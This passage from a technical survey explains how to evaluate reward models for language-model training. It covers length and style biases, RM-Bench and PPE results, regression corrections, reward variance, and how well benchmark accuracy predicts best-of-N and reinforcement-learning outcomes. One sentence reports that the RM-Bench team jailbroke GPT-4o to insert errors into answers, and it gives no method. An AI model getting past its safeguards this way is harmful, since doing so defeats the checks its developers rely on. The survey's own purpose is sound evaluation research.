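Changing the prompt requires even fewer resources, but it didn't work nearly as well. Telling the judges to ignore the order of the options reduced the average position effect only to 99% of its original strength. Asking them to check the options step by step reduced it to 92%, and adding worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced it to 66%. With the examples, the effect was still statistically significant in 11 of the 12 combinations of judge and dataset.

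## Score offsets from length, style and other surface features

A reward model can also add points for a feature of the answer itself, such as length or headings. Unlike a constant added to every score, this offset cancels only when both answers have the feature to the same degree. A swap test can't reveal it, because the offset stays with the answer when the order changes.

Let q be the part of a score that reflects quality and b(L) the part that depends only on the length L. The score gap is then

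s⁺ − s⁻ = (q⁺ − q⁻) + (b(L⁺) − b(L⁻))

Suppose a reward model gives the better of two answers 0.4 more points for quality, but also adds 0.1 points for every 100 words. If the better answer has 900 words and the other has 300, the better answer scores 1.0 points higher overall. If the lengths are swapped, it scores 0.2 points lower, and the model ranks the worse answer higher.

The same offset therefore raises accuracy on test sets where the winners tend to be longer and lowers it where they tend to be shorter. In PPE, the longer answer won about 60% of the human votes. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) points out that always picking the shorter answer gets 60% of the pairs right on RewardBench, and 90% on its Chat Hard subset. The table shows what would happen to a hypothetical reward model that is right on 85% of pairs when the winner is longer and 60% when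 it is shorter.

| Test set | Share of pairs where the winner is longer | Accuracy of the invented model |
|---|---|---|
| PPE, human votes | 60% | 75% |
| RewardBench | 40% | 70% |
| PPE, coding pairs | 31% | 68% |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 10% | 62.5% |

The model is the same in every row, so the whole 12.5-point spread comes from the test sets.

### RM-Bench: the same answers in three styles

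*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) measured the effect of style by giving reward models the same right and wrong answers in several styles. In one example, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a sentence about Schrödinger's cat a score of 4.48 when the sentence correctly mentioned quantum superposition and 4.47 when it wrongly mentioned quantum entanglement. Adding a clause to the end of the wrong sentence raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66, whereas the factual error had lowered the score by 0.01.

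The benchmark has 1,327 prompts on chat, code, mathematics and safety. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, both right and wrong. For chat, the team used a jailbreak to make GPT-4o put factual errors into good answers, and people checked the results. For code and mathematics, the team sampled several answers and used unit tests or known solutions to pick one right and one wrong.

These answers were detailed and used Markdown, a markup language for headings, lists and bold text. GPT-4o then rewrote each one as detailed plain text and as a short summary. Pairing each of the three versions of the right answer with each of the three versions of the wrong one gives nine pairs per prompt.

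| Right answer | Wrong answer: short | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed, with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Easy, normal and hard accuracy are each the average over the three cells with that label. If style had no effect on the scores, all three would be about equal. A model that scored responses only by how elaborate their style was would get 100% on easy pairs, 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones. Its overall average would be 50%, the same as random guessing, so the average alone can't reveal the style bias.

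Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model in the 2024 results, had an accuracy of 89.0% on easy pairs, 74.7% on normal pairs and 46.6% on hard pairs. Its normal accuracy is too high for guessing. Its hard accuracy, which Liu and colleagues compare with the 50% expected from guessing, is low because the style offset outweighs the difference in content on slightly more than half of the hard pairs. This happens more often in mathematics and code, where hard accuracy was 28.4% and 30.7% respectively.

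High hard accuracy can also reflect a style bias. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 69.4% on hard pairs, the best of the 20 models in the table, but only 57.5% on easy ones, apparently because it has the opposite bias and favours plain answers. The difference between easy and hard accuracy is therefore the better measure of how much style matters, and normal accuracy better measures how well a model recognises correct content.

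Even the normal pairs don't match perfectly in length. In the chat domain, wrong answers are about 16% longer than right ones in both detailed styles, so a preference for length lowers normal accuracy too.

### Similar RewardBench scores, different sensitivity to style

Peng and colleagues tested ten reward models on both benchmarks for their *WildReward* paper. These are five of them, with accuracies in percent.

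| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 38.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 93.9 | 92.2 | 76.5 | 47.8 | 44.4 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 79.4 | 74.2 | 62.8 | 16.6 |
| WildReward-8B | 86.0 | 83.5 | 78.4 | 69.7 | 13.8 |

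INF-ORM and the Skywork model score less than a point apart on RewardBench but 12 points apart on hard pairs. WildReward-8B scores nine points lower than INF-ORM on RewardBench but 16 points higher on hard pairs. A team that chose by RewardBench alone would pick one of the models whose rankings depend heavily on style.

The first three models get about 94% or 95% right on RewardBench but only 72% to 80% on RM-Bench's normal pairs. The differences in content may be easier to recognise on RewardBench, so the style offset reverses fewer verdicts. A preference for long answers is a less likely explanation because it doesn't help overall on RewardBench, where the winning answers tend to be shorter.

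INF-ORM is slightly better than WildReward-8B on normal pairs, so it may be the better choice if the policy writes all its answers in one style, but WildReward-8B looks safer if the style varies. Peng and colleagues suggest that style affects its scores less because real users complain about long, wrong answers, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

Figures from different RM-Bench tables aren't always comparable. Liu and colleagues report a hard accuracy of 50.7% for InternLM2-20B-Reward, against 62.8% in the table above. They weight the four domains equally, while Peng and colleagues seem to weight them by number of prompts. Only that weighting reproduces the 77.0% normal accuracy of Peng and colleagues' 4B model from its results in each domain. This difference in weighting would explain most of the gap in InternLM2's overall average.

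### Checks for length effects

The evaluator should first measure how often the longer answer wins in the test set, which is the accuracy of a rule that always picks the longer answer. On the correctness half of PPE, Frick and colleagues report that this rule scores between 48% and 52% on four of the five question sets, but only 31% on the coding set, MBPP-Plus. The average of 46% therefore understates the length imbalance in MBPP-Plus.

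A low score for this baseline is as much of a warning as a high one, because if picking the longer answer gets 31%, picking the shorter one gets about 69%. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, with 74%, was the only reward model in the PPE results to beat that on the coding pairs. Athene-RM-70B, the best model overall, got 68%. An evaluator should therefore report the scores of both rules and compare each reward model with the higher one.

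Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, traced the coding problem to one source. They used the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables, to compare whether an answer was correct with whether it was the longer of the two. If the correct answer is longer in a share p of the pairs, and no lengths tie,

φ = 2p − 1

The coefficient was between −0.13 and 0.05 for three language models' answers but −0.62 for Claude 3 Haiku's, which means that Haiku's correct answer was the longer one in only 19% of its pairs. Wang and colleagues left Haiku's answers out of their coding test. An evaluator should therefore repeat the length check for each domain and each model that wrote answers.

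The next check is to compute the reward model's accuracy separately for pairs with a longer winner and pairs with a shorter winner. Wang and colleagues did this for models they trained on up to 15 million pairs of replies from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, using votes as labels. Early in training, accuracy was 82% when the winner was longer and 57% when it was shorter. With more training data, the first figure stayed about the same and the second rose slowly. The average of the two, 69.5% early in training, estimates accuracy on a test set where length does not predict the winner.

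A difference between the two accuracies shows that the verdicts depend on length, or on something correlated with it, but not that they depend on it too much. Wang and colleagues also found that longer replies were more likely to win on StackExchange, but that the model's verdicts followed length more closely than the votes did. This finding has the same limitation, although they conclude from it that the model relied on length too much.

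Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of the time and a model can detect only which answer is longer. The model should give the longer answer a 60% probability in every pair. It would then pick the longer answer every time, so its choices would have a phi coefficient of 1 with length, compared with 0.2 for the labels, even though its probabilities are exactly right. Comparing the model's average probability with the actual win rate avoids this problem. If a model gives the longer answer an average probability of 70% and the longer answer wins only 60% of the time, the model overvalues length or something correlated with it.

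### Subtracting the score expected at each length

Huang and colleagues proposed a way to remove a length offset without retraining the model or collecting labels. They treat each score as the sum of a corrected score and a bias that depends only on length. The method estimates the bias as follows:

1. Score a large set of answers and record the length of each one.
2. For a given answer, take the fraction f of all the answers that are closest to it in length.
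3. Give each of these a weight of (1 − (d / d_max)³)³, where d is its difference in length from the given answer and d_max is the largest such difference in the group.
4. Fit a straight line through the weighted scores and read off the score expected at the given length.
5. Repeat the fit a few times, with less weight on answers whose scores are far from the line.
6. Subtract the expected score from the actual one.

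For example, suppose the expected score is 2.5 for an 800-word answer and 1.0 for a 200-word answer. If the long answer scores 3.0 and the short one scores 2.0, subtracting the expected scores leaves 0.5 and 1.0, so the short answer ranks higher after the correction.

Because the fit is local, it can capture a bias that follows a curve, such as a score that rises up to 500 words and then levels off. The team corrected 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on a single processor, and a few hundred answers were enough for an improvement. They used f = 0.9 on RewardBench, which has about 6,000 answers, and f = 1/3 on larger sets.

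The usual alternative to the regression is to subtract a fixed penalty for each character, but the right penalty depends on the scale of the scores. A penalty of 0.001 points per character had no useful effect on one reward model's rankings of language models and made another's worse. The regression adapts to each model's scale.

In the 2024 test on RewardBench, local regression raised the accuracy of 33 reward models by about 2.9 points on average, though it made five of them worse, by about one point at most. It also reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02. Applying the fixed penalty before the regression increased the average gain to 3.11 points. Using the same regression method to correct for the number of headings, lists and bold phrases raised accuracy by 1.9 points. Correcting for these and length together raised it by 2.6 points,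 less than correcting for length alone.

The accuracy gain does not by itself show that the correction removed a length bias. The preferred answer is the shorter one in 60% of RewardBench pairs, so a correction that favours shorter answers can raise accuracy even if the original scores had no bias. Huang and colleagues found the largest average gain when they deliberately made the scores favour short answers by multiplying the correction by 1.4.

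Their training experiment is more convincing. They used original or corrected scores to choose the training pairs for two language models, with two reward models each. Corrected scores raised the trained models' win rates by 7 to 10 points on AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts for length, and made their answers shorter. Average results on eight other benchmarks, including tests of knowledge and mathematics, fell after training with either set of scores, but fell less with the corrected ones.

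### When longer answers really are better

The correction assumes that long and short answers in the dataset are equally good on average. If they aren't, the expected score at each length includes a real difference in quality, and subtracting that score removes it. Suppose 800-word answers are really 0.6 points better than 200-word ones on average, and the reward model adds a further 0.9 for length. The regression estimates a difference of 1.5, and the correction subtracts all of it. An average long answer and an average short one then get the same corrected score, although the long one is better.

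This is a realistic problem. Wang and colleagues found that longer StackExchange replies tend to get more votes, and suggest that these replies often took more effort. In *Long-form RewardBench*, a benchmark of long answers, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) report that the chosen answers average 3,208 tokens (words or parts of words) and the rejected ones 2,741. They similarly interpret the difference as a sign of useful detail rather than a bias towards wordiness.

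But language models supplied the labels for four of the benchmark's five subsets, and those models may favour length themselves. The chosen answers are on average 33% to 55% longer in these four subsets, but only 5% longer in the fifth, where the label depends on whether a mathematical solution is correct. This is a reason to doubt that all of the extra length is useful, though it isn't conclusive because the tasks differ.

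Labelled pairs can show how much of the offset to remove, if they come from the kind of prompts and answers that the reward model will score in use. The evaluator fits

P(A beats B) = σ(α × (s_A − s_B) + β × (L_A − L_B))

and looks at β. If it is close to zero, the scores already give length about the right weight. If it is negative, they give it too much. A positive β means that they give it too little, and subtracting the expected score would make the model worse.

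For example, if α is 0.8 and β is −0.2 per 100 words, the model gives 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 points too much for each 100 words. If the regression on unlabelled answers finds that scores rise by 0.4 points per 100 words, the team should subtract only 0.25 / 0.4, or about 60%, of the expected score. Huang, Qiu and colleagues' method allows this through the multiplier that they set to 1.4 on RewardBench.

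Wang and colleagues used a similar formula in their evaluation, with length, lists, headings and bold text as features. For one 7-billion-parameter reward model, this raised accuracy from 62.1% to 63.3% on PPE's human votes and from 51.9% to 78.3% on RM-Bench's original chat pairs. However, they chose the weights to fit the test labels, so the formula can also raise accuracy by fitting patterns in the test set. On Chat Hard, even a model that gave every answer the same score could reach about 90%, because the fitted weights would favor the shorter answer. Estimating the weights on separate prompts and applying them unchanged to the test is safer.

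Human annotators can also favour longer responses, and the regression would then count this bias as quality. Wang and colleagues found that adjusting for style changed their results considerably on Chatbot Arena votes and GPT-4's labels, but hardly at all on HelpSteer2. They think this may be because HelpSteer2's trained annotators followed detailed guidelines.

A more direct test is to add words to an answer without adding information and compare the reward model's scores for the two versions. If the longer version scores higher and careful annotators don't prefer it, the higher score reflects a bias. RM-Bench's rewritten answers come close to this test, but they also change the content. In the chat domain, summarizing cut the right answers from 351 tokens to 40, which must have removed useful detail. In the safety domain, taking out the Markdown cut the right answers from 385 tokens to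 172, so the rewriting clearly removed more than formatting. A higher score for the detailed version of a right answer may therefore be justified.

### Where the error is in a long answer

Length can also make errors harder for a reward model to detect. Huang, He and colleagues tested this by having Gemini 2.5 answer 100 prompts at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted factual errors or harmful statements into one copy of each answer, and similar but correct or harmless statements in the same places in another copy. The two copies in each of the resulting 7,200 pairs have nearly the same length and style, so any length offset largely cancels.

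The team tested one generative model, GPT-4o, and one scalar reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which returns a number directly.

| | GPT-4o | Skywork scalar model |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | Accuracy generally falls | Little change |
| Errors near the beginning | Higher accuracy | Lower accuracy |
| Errors in the middle | Lower accuracy | Lower than near the end |
| Errors near the end | Higher accuracy | Highest accuracy |

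GPT-4o's decline is more striking because the longer answers contained more errors, about one per 1,000 tokens. Its results fit language models' frequent failure to notice information in the middle of a long input. For the scalar model, Huang, He and colleagues suggest that because the prompt comes first, training pairs differ mainly towards the end of the input, so the model learns to attend to the end. They didn't test this explanation.

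Subtracting the score expected at each length can't correct these failures, which require a wider gap between the scores of the good copy and the flawed one. Both copies have nearly the same expected score, so subtracting it barely changes the gap.

The test used only one model of each type, so it can't show that all generative and scalar models behave this way. A second experiment gives some evidence that the two types respond differently to length. The team divided 30,000 preference pairs into four groups by length and trained both types of reward model on each group. Scalar models did about equally well on the benchmark whichever group they had trained on, while generative models tended to do better after training on longer answers.

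A reward model whose results change little with length can still be inaccurate on long answers. Most scalar models got only about 70% of the benchmark's mathematical reasoning pairs right, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a generative model, got 90.2%. A team whose policy writes long answers can insert errors near the beginning, in the middle and near the end of the policy's samples, and compare the reward model's accuracy at each place. If a scalar model misses early errors, the team could add training pairs whose answers differ only near the beginning, though Huang, He and colleagues didn't try this.

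## Whether test accuracy predicts results in use

Test accuracy helps a team choose a reward model only if more accurate reward models select better answers or train better policies. Checking this takes a lot of compute and work, because each reward model needs its own training run and someone has to judge the resulting policy. The few studies that have checked reach different conclusions, partly because they used the reward models in different ways.

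### Nine reward models ranked by human votes

Frick and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2024, when they built PPE. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored them all. For each reward model, the team built training pairs by taking its top-scoring answer to each prompt as the chosen one and an answer from a randomly drawn rank as the rejected one. They then trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each of the nine sets of pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely without using the reward model again.

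Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the nine policies with one another and with three unmodified Llama models, casting 12,190 votes in six days. The policy trained with Athene-RM-70B rated highest of the nine, at 1216, and the one trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward rated lowest, at 1172. On the usual rating scale, that gap means people prefer the higher-rated policy's answer about 56% of the time. Four of the nine policies rated slightly below the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at 1178, but those differences are within the margin of error.

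Accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted the ratings better than any other measure. The two Athene models had the highest accuracy of the nine and produced the two best policies, while Nemotron-4-340B-Reward and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with fewer than 60% of the votes and produced two of the worst. Accuracy on pairs of right and wrong answers predicted the ratings less well. InternLM2-20B-Reward did better on those pairs than its 7-billion-parameter version (63% to 60%), but its policy was rated 31 points lower. PPE also measures whether a reward model ranks the 20 language models that wrote the answers in the same order as people do, and this had almost no correlation with the ratings.

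A reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted the ratings better than its average score did. Frick and colleagues put the scores for six categories of prompt, such as coding and mathematics, on a common scale and compared the low end of each model's range with the ratings. The correlation rose to as much as 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any domain where the reward model is weak. However, the policies in this experiment never queried the reward model during training, so they could pick up a weakness only from wrongly labelled pairs.

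With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.96. It is also the highest of many correlations the team computed, so it is likely an overestimate.

Scores on RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings. But the team had picked the nine models partly for their high RewardBench scores, and differences among top scorers may mostly reflect noise or tuning to the test. The result is a good reason not to choose between leading models by their RewardBench scores. It doesn't show that a low-scoring model would have trained an equally good policy.

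### Best-of-16 and reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict results in two uses. In the first, 113 reward models each picked the answer they scored highest from 16 answers to each question. The questions came from seven benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of its picks was 0.87. Of RewardBench 2's six domains, Factuality had the highest correlation, and Math predicted results on mathematics and coding especially well.

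Such a high correlation depends partly on including some very bad reward models. Across the 17 models the paper lists individually, the correlation between the two scores is 0.91, but it falls to 0.65 without the three weakest. A team choosing among decent reward models should expect a correlation closer to 0.65.

The answers came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak policy. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger policies, but more of the 16 answers from those policies were right, so the reward models had fewer wrong answers to reject. The benchmark may therefore predict best-of-N results less well for a strong policy on easy questions.

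The second use was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The team trained Tulu 3 8B SFT separately with each of the 17 reward models and averaged each resulting model's scores on nine benchmarks. Before this training, Tulu 3 8B SFT averaged 54.1.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine good ones that match the policy and prompts | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
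| Three poor ones that match the policy and prompts | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Two trained on different prompts | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

In the first row, reward models whose RewardBench 2 scores spanned 18.7 points produced almost equally good policies after PPO. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.5. The team reported the best checkpoint over various settings for every run, which may have hidden some differences. Still, a reward model evidently needs to be good enough for PPO, and beyond that point a higher benchmark score didn't help here.

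The three reward models in the last row had the highest benchmark scores and made the best picks from 16 answers, yet they barely improved the policy through PPO. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the reward models and the policy starting from different models. The two starting models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT, were not even very different, since both are fine-tuned from the same base model.

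Other benchmarks didn't reveal the problem either. Two of the 17 reward models each agreed with 63.5% of PPE's human votes, but PPO scored 59.5 with the matched model and 56.4 with the mismatched one.

It is unclear how general the effect is, because the evidence comes from only three such reward models and one policy. In the PPE experiment, the Llama policy trained with InternLM2-7B-Reward ranked third, even though that reward model comes from a different model family. A mismatch may therefore do less harm when the reward model only labels a fixed set of pairs, but one example can't establish that. Malik and colleagues recommend that teams apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

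### How a perfectly accurate reward model can teach slowly

Reinforcement learning depends on how far apart a reward model's scores are, which accuracy does not measure. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this by reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to a policy's answers to the same prompt. It equals half the average squared score gap between two answers drawn at random from the policy.

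Suppose a policy is equally likely to give any of three answers, whose true quality is 0, 0.5 and 1. The table compares three reward models.

| | Scores | Accuracy | Reward variance | Initial rate of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model G | 0, 0.5, 1 | 100% | 0.167 | 100 |
| Model H | 0, 0.005, 0.01 | 100% | 0.0000167 | 1 |
| Model I | 0, 1, 0.5 | 67% | 0.167 | 50 |

In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, the policy's preference for an answer changes in proportion to

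probability of the answer × (its score − the average score)

With model G, the changes for the three answers are −0.167, 0 and 0.167. With model H, they are a hundredth as large, so the policy takes 100 times as long to improve by the same amount if there is no penalty for moving away from its starting point.

Model I wrongly scores the second answer above the third, but at first it still improves the policy 50 times as fast as model H. When the answers are equally likely, the initial rate of improvement is proportional to the covariance between the scores and true quality, so it depends on both the ranking and the spread of the scores. Training with model I eventually makes the policy give the second answer every time, so average quality rises at first and then falls back to 0.5, where it began. Training with model H eventually gets the policy to the best answer.

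Razin and colleagues prove that this can happen with real language models' way of generating text, not only with a list of three answers. If V is the average reward variance over the training prompts at the start, the time needed to raise average quality by a given amount is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3)

This is only a lower bound. Model H's variance is 10,000 times smaller than model G's, so its minimum time is about 21.5 times longer, but its actual time in the example is 100 times longer. A second theorem covers a simplified policy with a separate adjustable parameter for every possible answer. It shows that training this policy with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training it with an almost completely inaccurate one. Both results assume very small training steps and exact gradients, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples.

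### How far normalising the scores helps

Rescaling the scores to a standard spread would completely solve the problem with model H, because multiplying its scores by 100 gives model G.

Scaling all of a reward model's scores by a single factor doesn't ensure enough variance on every prompt. The scores may have a standard deviation of 1 across many prompts and policies but differ by only 0.01 among one policy's answers to one prompt. Dividing by the overall standard deviation would leave that difference at 0.01. Razin and colleagues put their reward models on the same scale before comparing them, and reward variance still ranged from 0.111 to 0.630.

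Some methods, such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), normalise the scores for each prompt separately. GRPO subtracts the average score of the sampled answers and divides by their standard deviation, so model H's scores would become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, the same as model G's. Normalising also magnifies errors. If each of model H's scores contained a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, two neighbouring answers would be ranked correctly only 64% of the time, yet GRPO would treat the difference between them as a strong signal.

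Normalisation can't help with answers the policy hardly ever generates. If the only good answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a sample of eight answers will include it 0.8% of the time. The other samples contain no good answer to reward, however accurate the reward model is.

### The evidence for reward variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues treated an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the measure of true quality. They trained five reward models on its preferences, using different mixtures of answers from the policy and from other models. They made a sixth by reducing the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They then used each of the six to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, by reinforcement learning.

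| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version improved true quality much more slowly than less accurate models did. Across all six models, the improvement after one pass through the training data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy.

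The team built the squeezed model specifically to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. Among the other five reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers have a correlation of 0.999, so the experiment can't show which of the two made some of them better for training the policy. It does confirm that accuracy alone isn't enough, and that a reward model can be highly accurate on other models' answers but perform poorly on the policy's own.

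High variance doesn't guarantee the best results either. In a test of four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance with every policy. Policies trained with it gained the most on its own scores but didn't reach the highest true quality, because it was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed from policy to policy.

An evaluator can estimate reward variance without labels. For a rough comparison, it is enough to sample eight or more answers to each of a few hundred training prompts, score them with the normalisation that training will use, and average the variance within each prompt. If the reward model can give the same answer different scores, the evaluator should also score some answers repeatedly and subtract the variance between repeats. Otherwise, noise will make the reward model look more useful for training than it is.

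### Similar accuracy, different policies

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied how much of the variation in optimisation results accuracy leaves unexplained. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model served in turn as the measure of true quality, with each of the other nine as a stand-in for it, giving 90 pairs. The outcome for each pair was the improvement in true quality from optimising against the stand-in, divided by the improvement from optimising against true quality directly.

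The correlation between the stand-in's accuracy and this outcome was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. More accurate stand-ins generally led to better results, but some with similar accuracy led to very different ones.

If a reward model's errors were independent random noise, accuracy would determine the outcome. Suppose both true quality and the noise follow normal distributions. Wen and colleagues calculated numerically how much of an increase in the reward model's score is then a real improvement, but the relationship also has a simple formula:

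real share of the increase = sin²(π × (accuracy − ½))

At 72% accuracy, 41% of the increase is real, and at 90% accuracy, 90% is. Some experimental results fell far from this curve. Stronger best-of-N selection hardly ever reduced quality when one reward model was the measure of true quality, but with another as the measure, quality declined noticeably for almost every stand-in, even at similar accuracies. Errors that favour particular kinds of answers can cause such declines, since stronger optimisation selects more of those answers.

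Wen and colleagues also found that the test pairs that best predict results differ between best-of-N and PPO. For best-of-N, accuracy was most predictive on pairs with a better answer from the middle of the quality range and a worse one from lower down. For PPO, the most predictive pairs had a better answer near the top and a worse one in the middle. They explain that PPO pushes the policy further, so the reward model scores more very good answers. Their PPO runs had no penalty for drifting from the starting policy, which probably strengthened this effect.

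With best-of-N, test accuracy predicted results better when the test pairs and the prompts covered the same subject. Accuracy on mathematics pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with results on mathematics prompts, compared with 0.24 for accuracy on coding pairs. This pattern didn't hold for PPO, where accuracy on mathematics pairs had a correlation of only 0.15 with results on mathematics prompts.

Calibration was a poor predictor of results in both uses. On test sets with five answers per prompt, expected calibration error had correlations of 0.17 with best-of-N results and 0.06 with PPO results, compared with 0.66 and 0.67 for accuracy. This is plausible, since selecting the highest-scoring answer doesn't require calibrated probabilities.

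Testing reward models on the policy's own answers didn't consistently improve Wen and colleagues' predictions, which seems to conflict with Razin and colleagues' results. A likely explanation is that Wen and colleagues' reward models differed only in how many training labels were wrong, which would raise or lower accuracy on all kinds of answers together. Razin and colleagues varied which answers the reward models trained on, so accuracy on the policy's answers and on other answers moved in opposite directions. Real reward models also differ in their training data, so it is safer to test on the policy's own answers.

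### Personal preferences and reasoning judges

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built 2,830 pairs of answers in which both are generally good but only one meets a particular user's needs. The best model tested, Gemini-3-Flash, reached at most 75.94% accuracy in any of three subject areas. The team then used six scalar reward models for best-of-16 selection and PPO with a policy of only 0.5 billion parameters. A language model judged the results.

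The paper concludes that accuracy on the benchmark faithfully predicts results in use, but its evidence is weak. Across six models, the rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, and a random order would do at least that well about 33% and 25% of the time. A measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking looks much better, at 0.92 and 0.93, but it can depend on where one or two models rank. The paper defends the rankings with narrow confidence intervals for each model's accuracy. These show that the test has enough pairs, but they don't show that six models are enough to measure a correlation.

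In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared pairwise judges that write out their reasoning with judges that return only a verdict. They trained both in five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to predict a larger judge's preferences on short stories. They then used the trained judges for online DPO, where the current policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and the judge picks the better story in each pair. The larger judge rated the resulting policies.

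The reasoning judges were more accurate on the fixed test pairs at every size, but the verdict-only judges trained policies with better peak performance in seven of eight comparisons. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in five of them. More training also raised one reasoning judge's accuracy from 79.2% at 250 steps to 82.3% at 300, but the 250-step version trained a better policy.

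Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing a 4-billion-parameter verdict-only judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the policy's peak rating from 1488 to 1719. But among the reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

The two kinds of judge also had different training methods, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning itself makes a judge worse for training policies. The larger judge also returned only verdicts, so it may have shared preferences with the verdict-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues had a different language model compare 80 pairs of stories from the trained policies, it preferred the verdict-only side in 42, or about half. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained with the verdict-only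 judge began with the same line, so a high rating didn't guarantee variety.

Low reward variance probably doesn't explain this reversal, because online DPO uses only the winner of each pair, not the size of the score gap. The judges may have differed in how well they handled the policy's new stories, which were unlike the human-written ones in the test. The study didn't measure this reliably.

### Which measurements matter for each use

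The results are easier to reconcile when we consider what each method takes from the reward model.

| Use | What it takes from the reward model | Most relevant measurement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | The highest-scoring answer | Accuracy with several answers per prompt, in the right subject | Tested by Malik and colleagues and Wen and colleagues |
| Offline training on labelled pairs | A chosen and a rejected answer | Accuracy on human pairs, especially in the weakest categories | Tested by Frick and colleagues with nine reward models and one policy |
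| Online training with scores | Score differences between the policy's current answers | Reward variance, and accuracy on the policy's better answers | Partly tested by Razin and colleagues and Wen and colleagues |
| Online training with verdicts | The winner of each new pair | Accuracy on pairs from the current policy | Inferred from the results of Raychev and colleagues |

Accuracy is most closely connected to results in best-of-N, for which Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. Offline training ignores the size of the score gaps unless a team uses them to filter or weight the pairs. Online reinforcement learning uses the gaps directly and keeps changing the answers, so accuracy on a fixed test set is a weaker predictor of its results.

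None of these studies grouped test pairs by how strongly people preferred the winner and then checked which group's accuracy best predicted how well the trained policy performed. Wen and colleagues' quality ranges come closest, but a top answer paired with a middling one isn't necessarily a close pair. It is therefore an inference that errors on clear pairs matter most for best-of-N with many answers, or that close pairs matter more late in training.

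The same is true of position bias. Raychev and colleagues ran their judges in both orders and discarded pairs with conflicting verdicts, but they didn't compare this with using a single order. We have good reason to expect a judge with a strong position bias to train a worse policy, but these experiments don't show how large a bias a team can safely ignore.

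## Combining the checks and reporting the result

The checks affect one another because a position offset changes the score gaps, which determine which pairs pass a confidence filter. An evaluator should therefore correct for position first, then compute accuracy at each preference strength, and filter by confidence last.

### Why the order of the steps matters

Suppose the first slot adds 1.0 to a pairwise judge's score, and a team keeps only verdicts with an absolute score of at least 1.

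| Gap without the offset | Slot of the winner | Score, first minus second | Verdict | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | First | 1.4 | Right | Kept |
| 0.4 | Second | 0.6 | Wrong | Dropped |
| 1.5 | First | 2.5 | Right | Kept |
| 1.5 | Second | −0.5 | Right | Dropped |

The filter keeps both pairs if the winner comes first and neither if it comes second, so the filtered accuracy partly measures the winner's position. If the team subtracts the offset before filtering, the filter keeps the pair with the gap of 1.5 and drops the other, regardless of the order of the responses.

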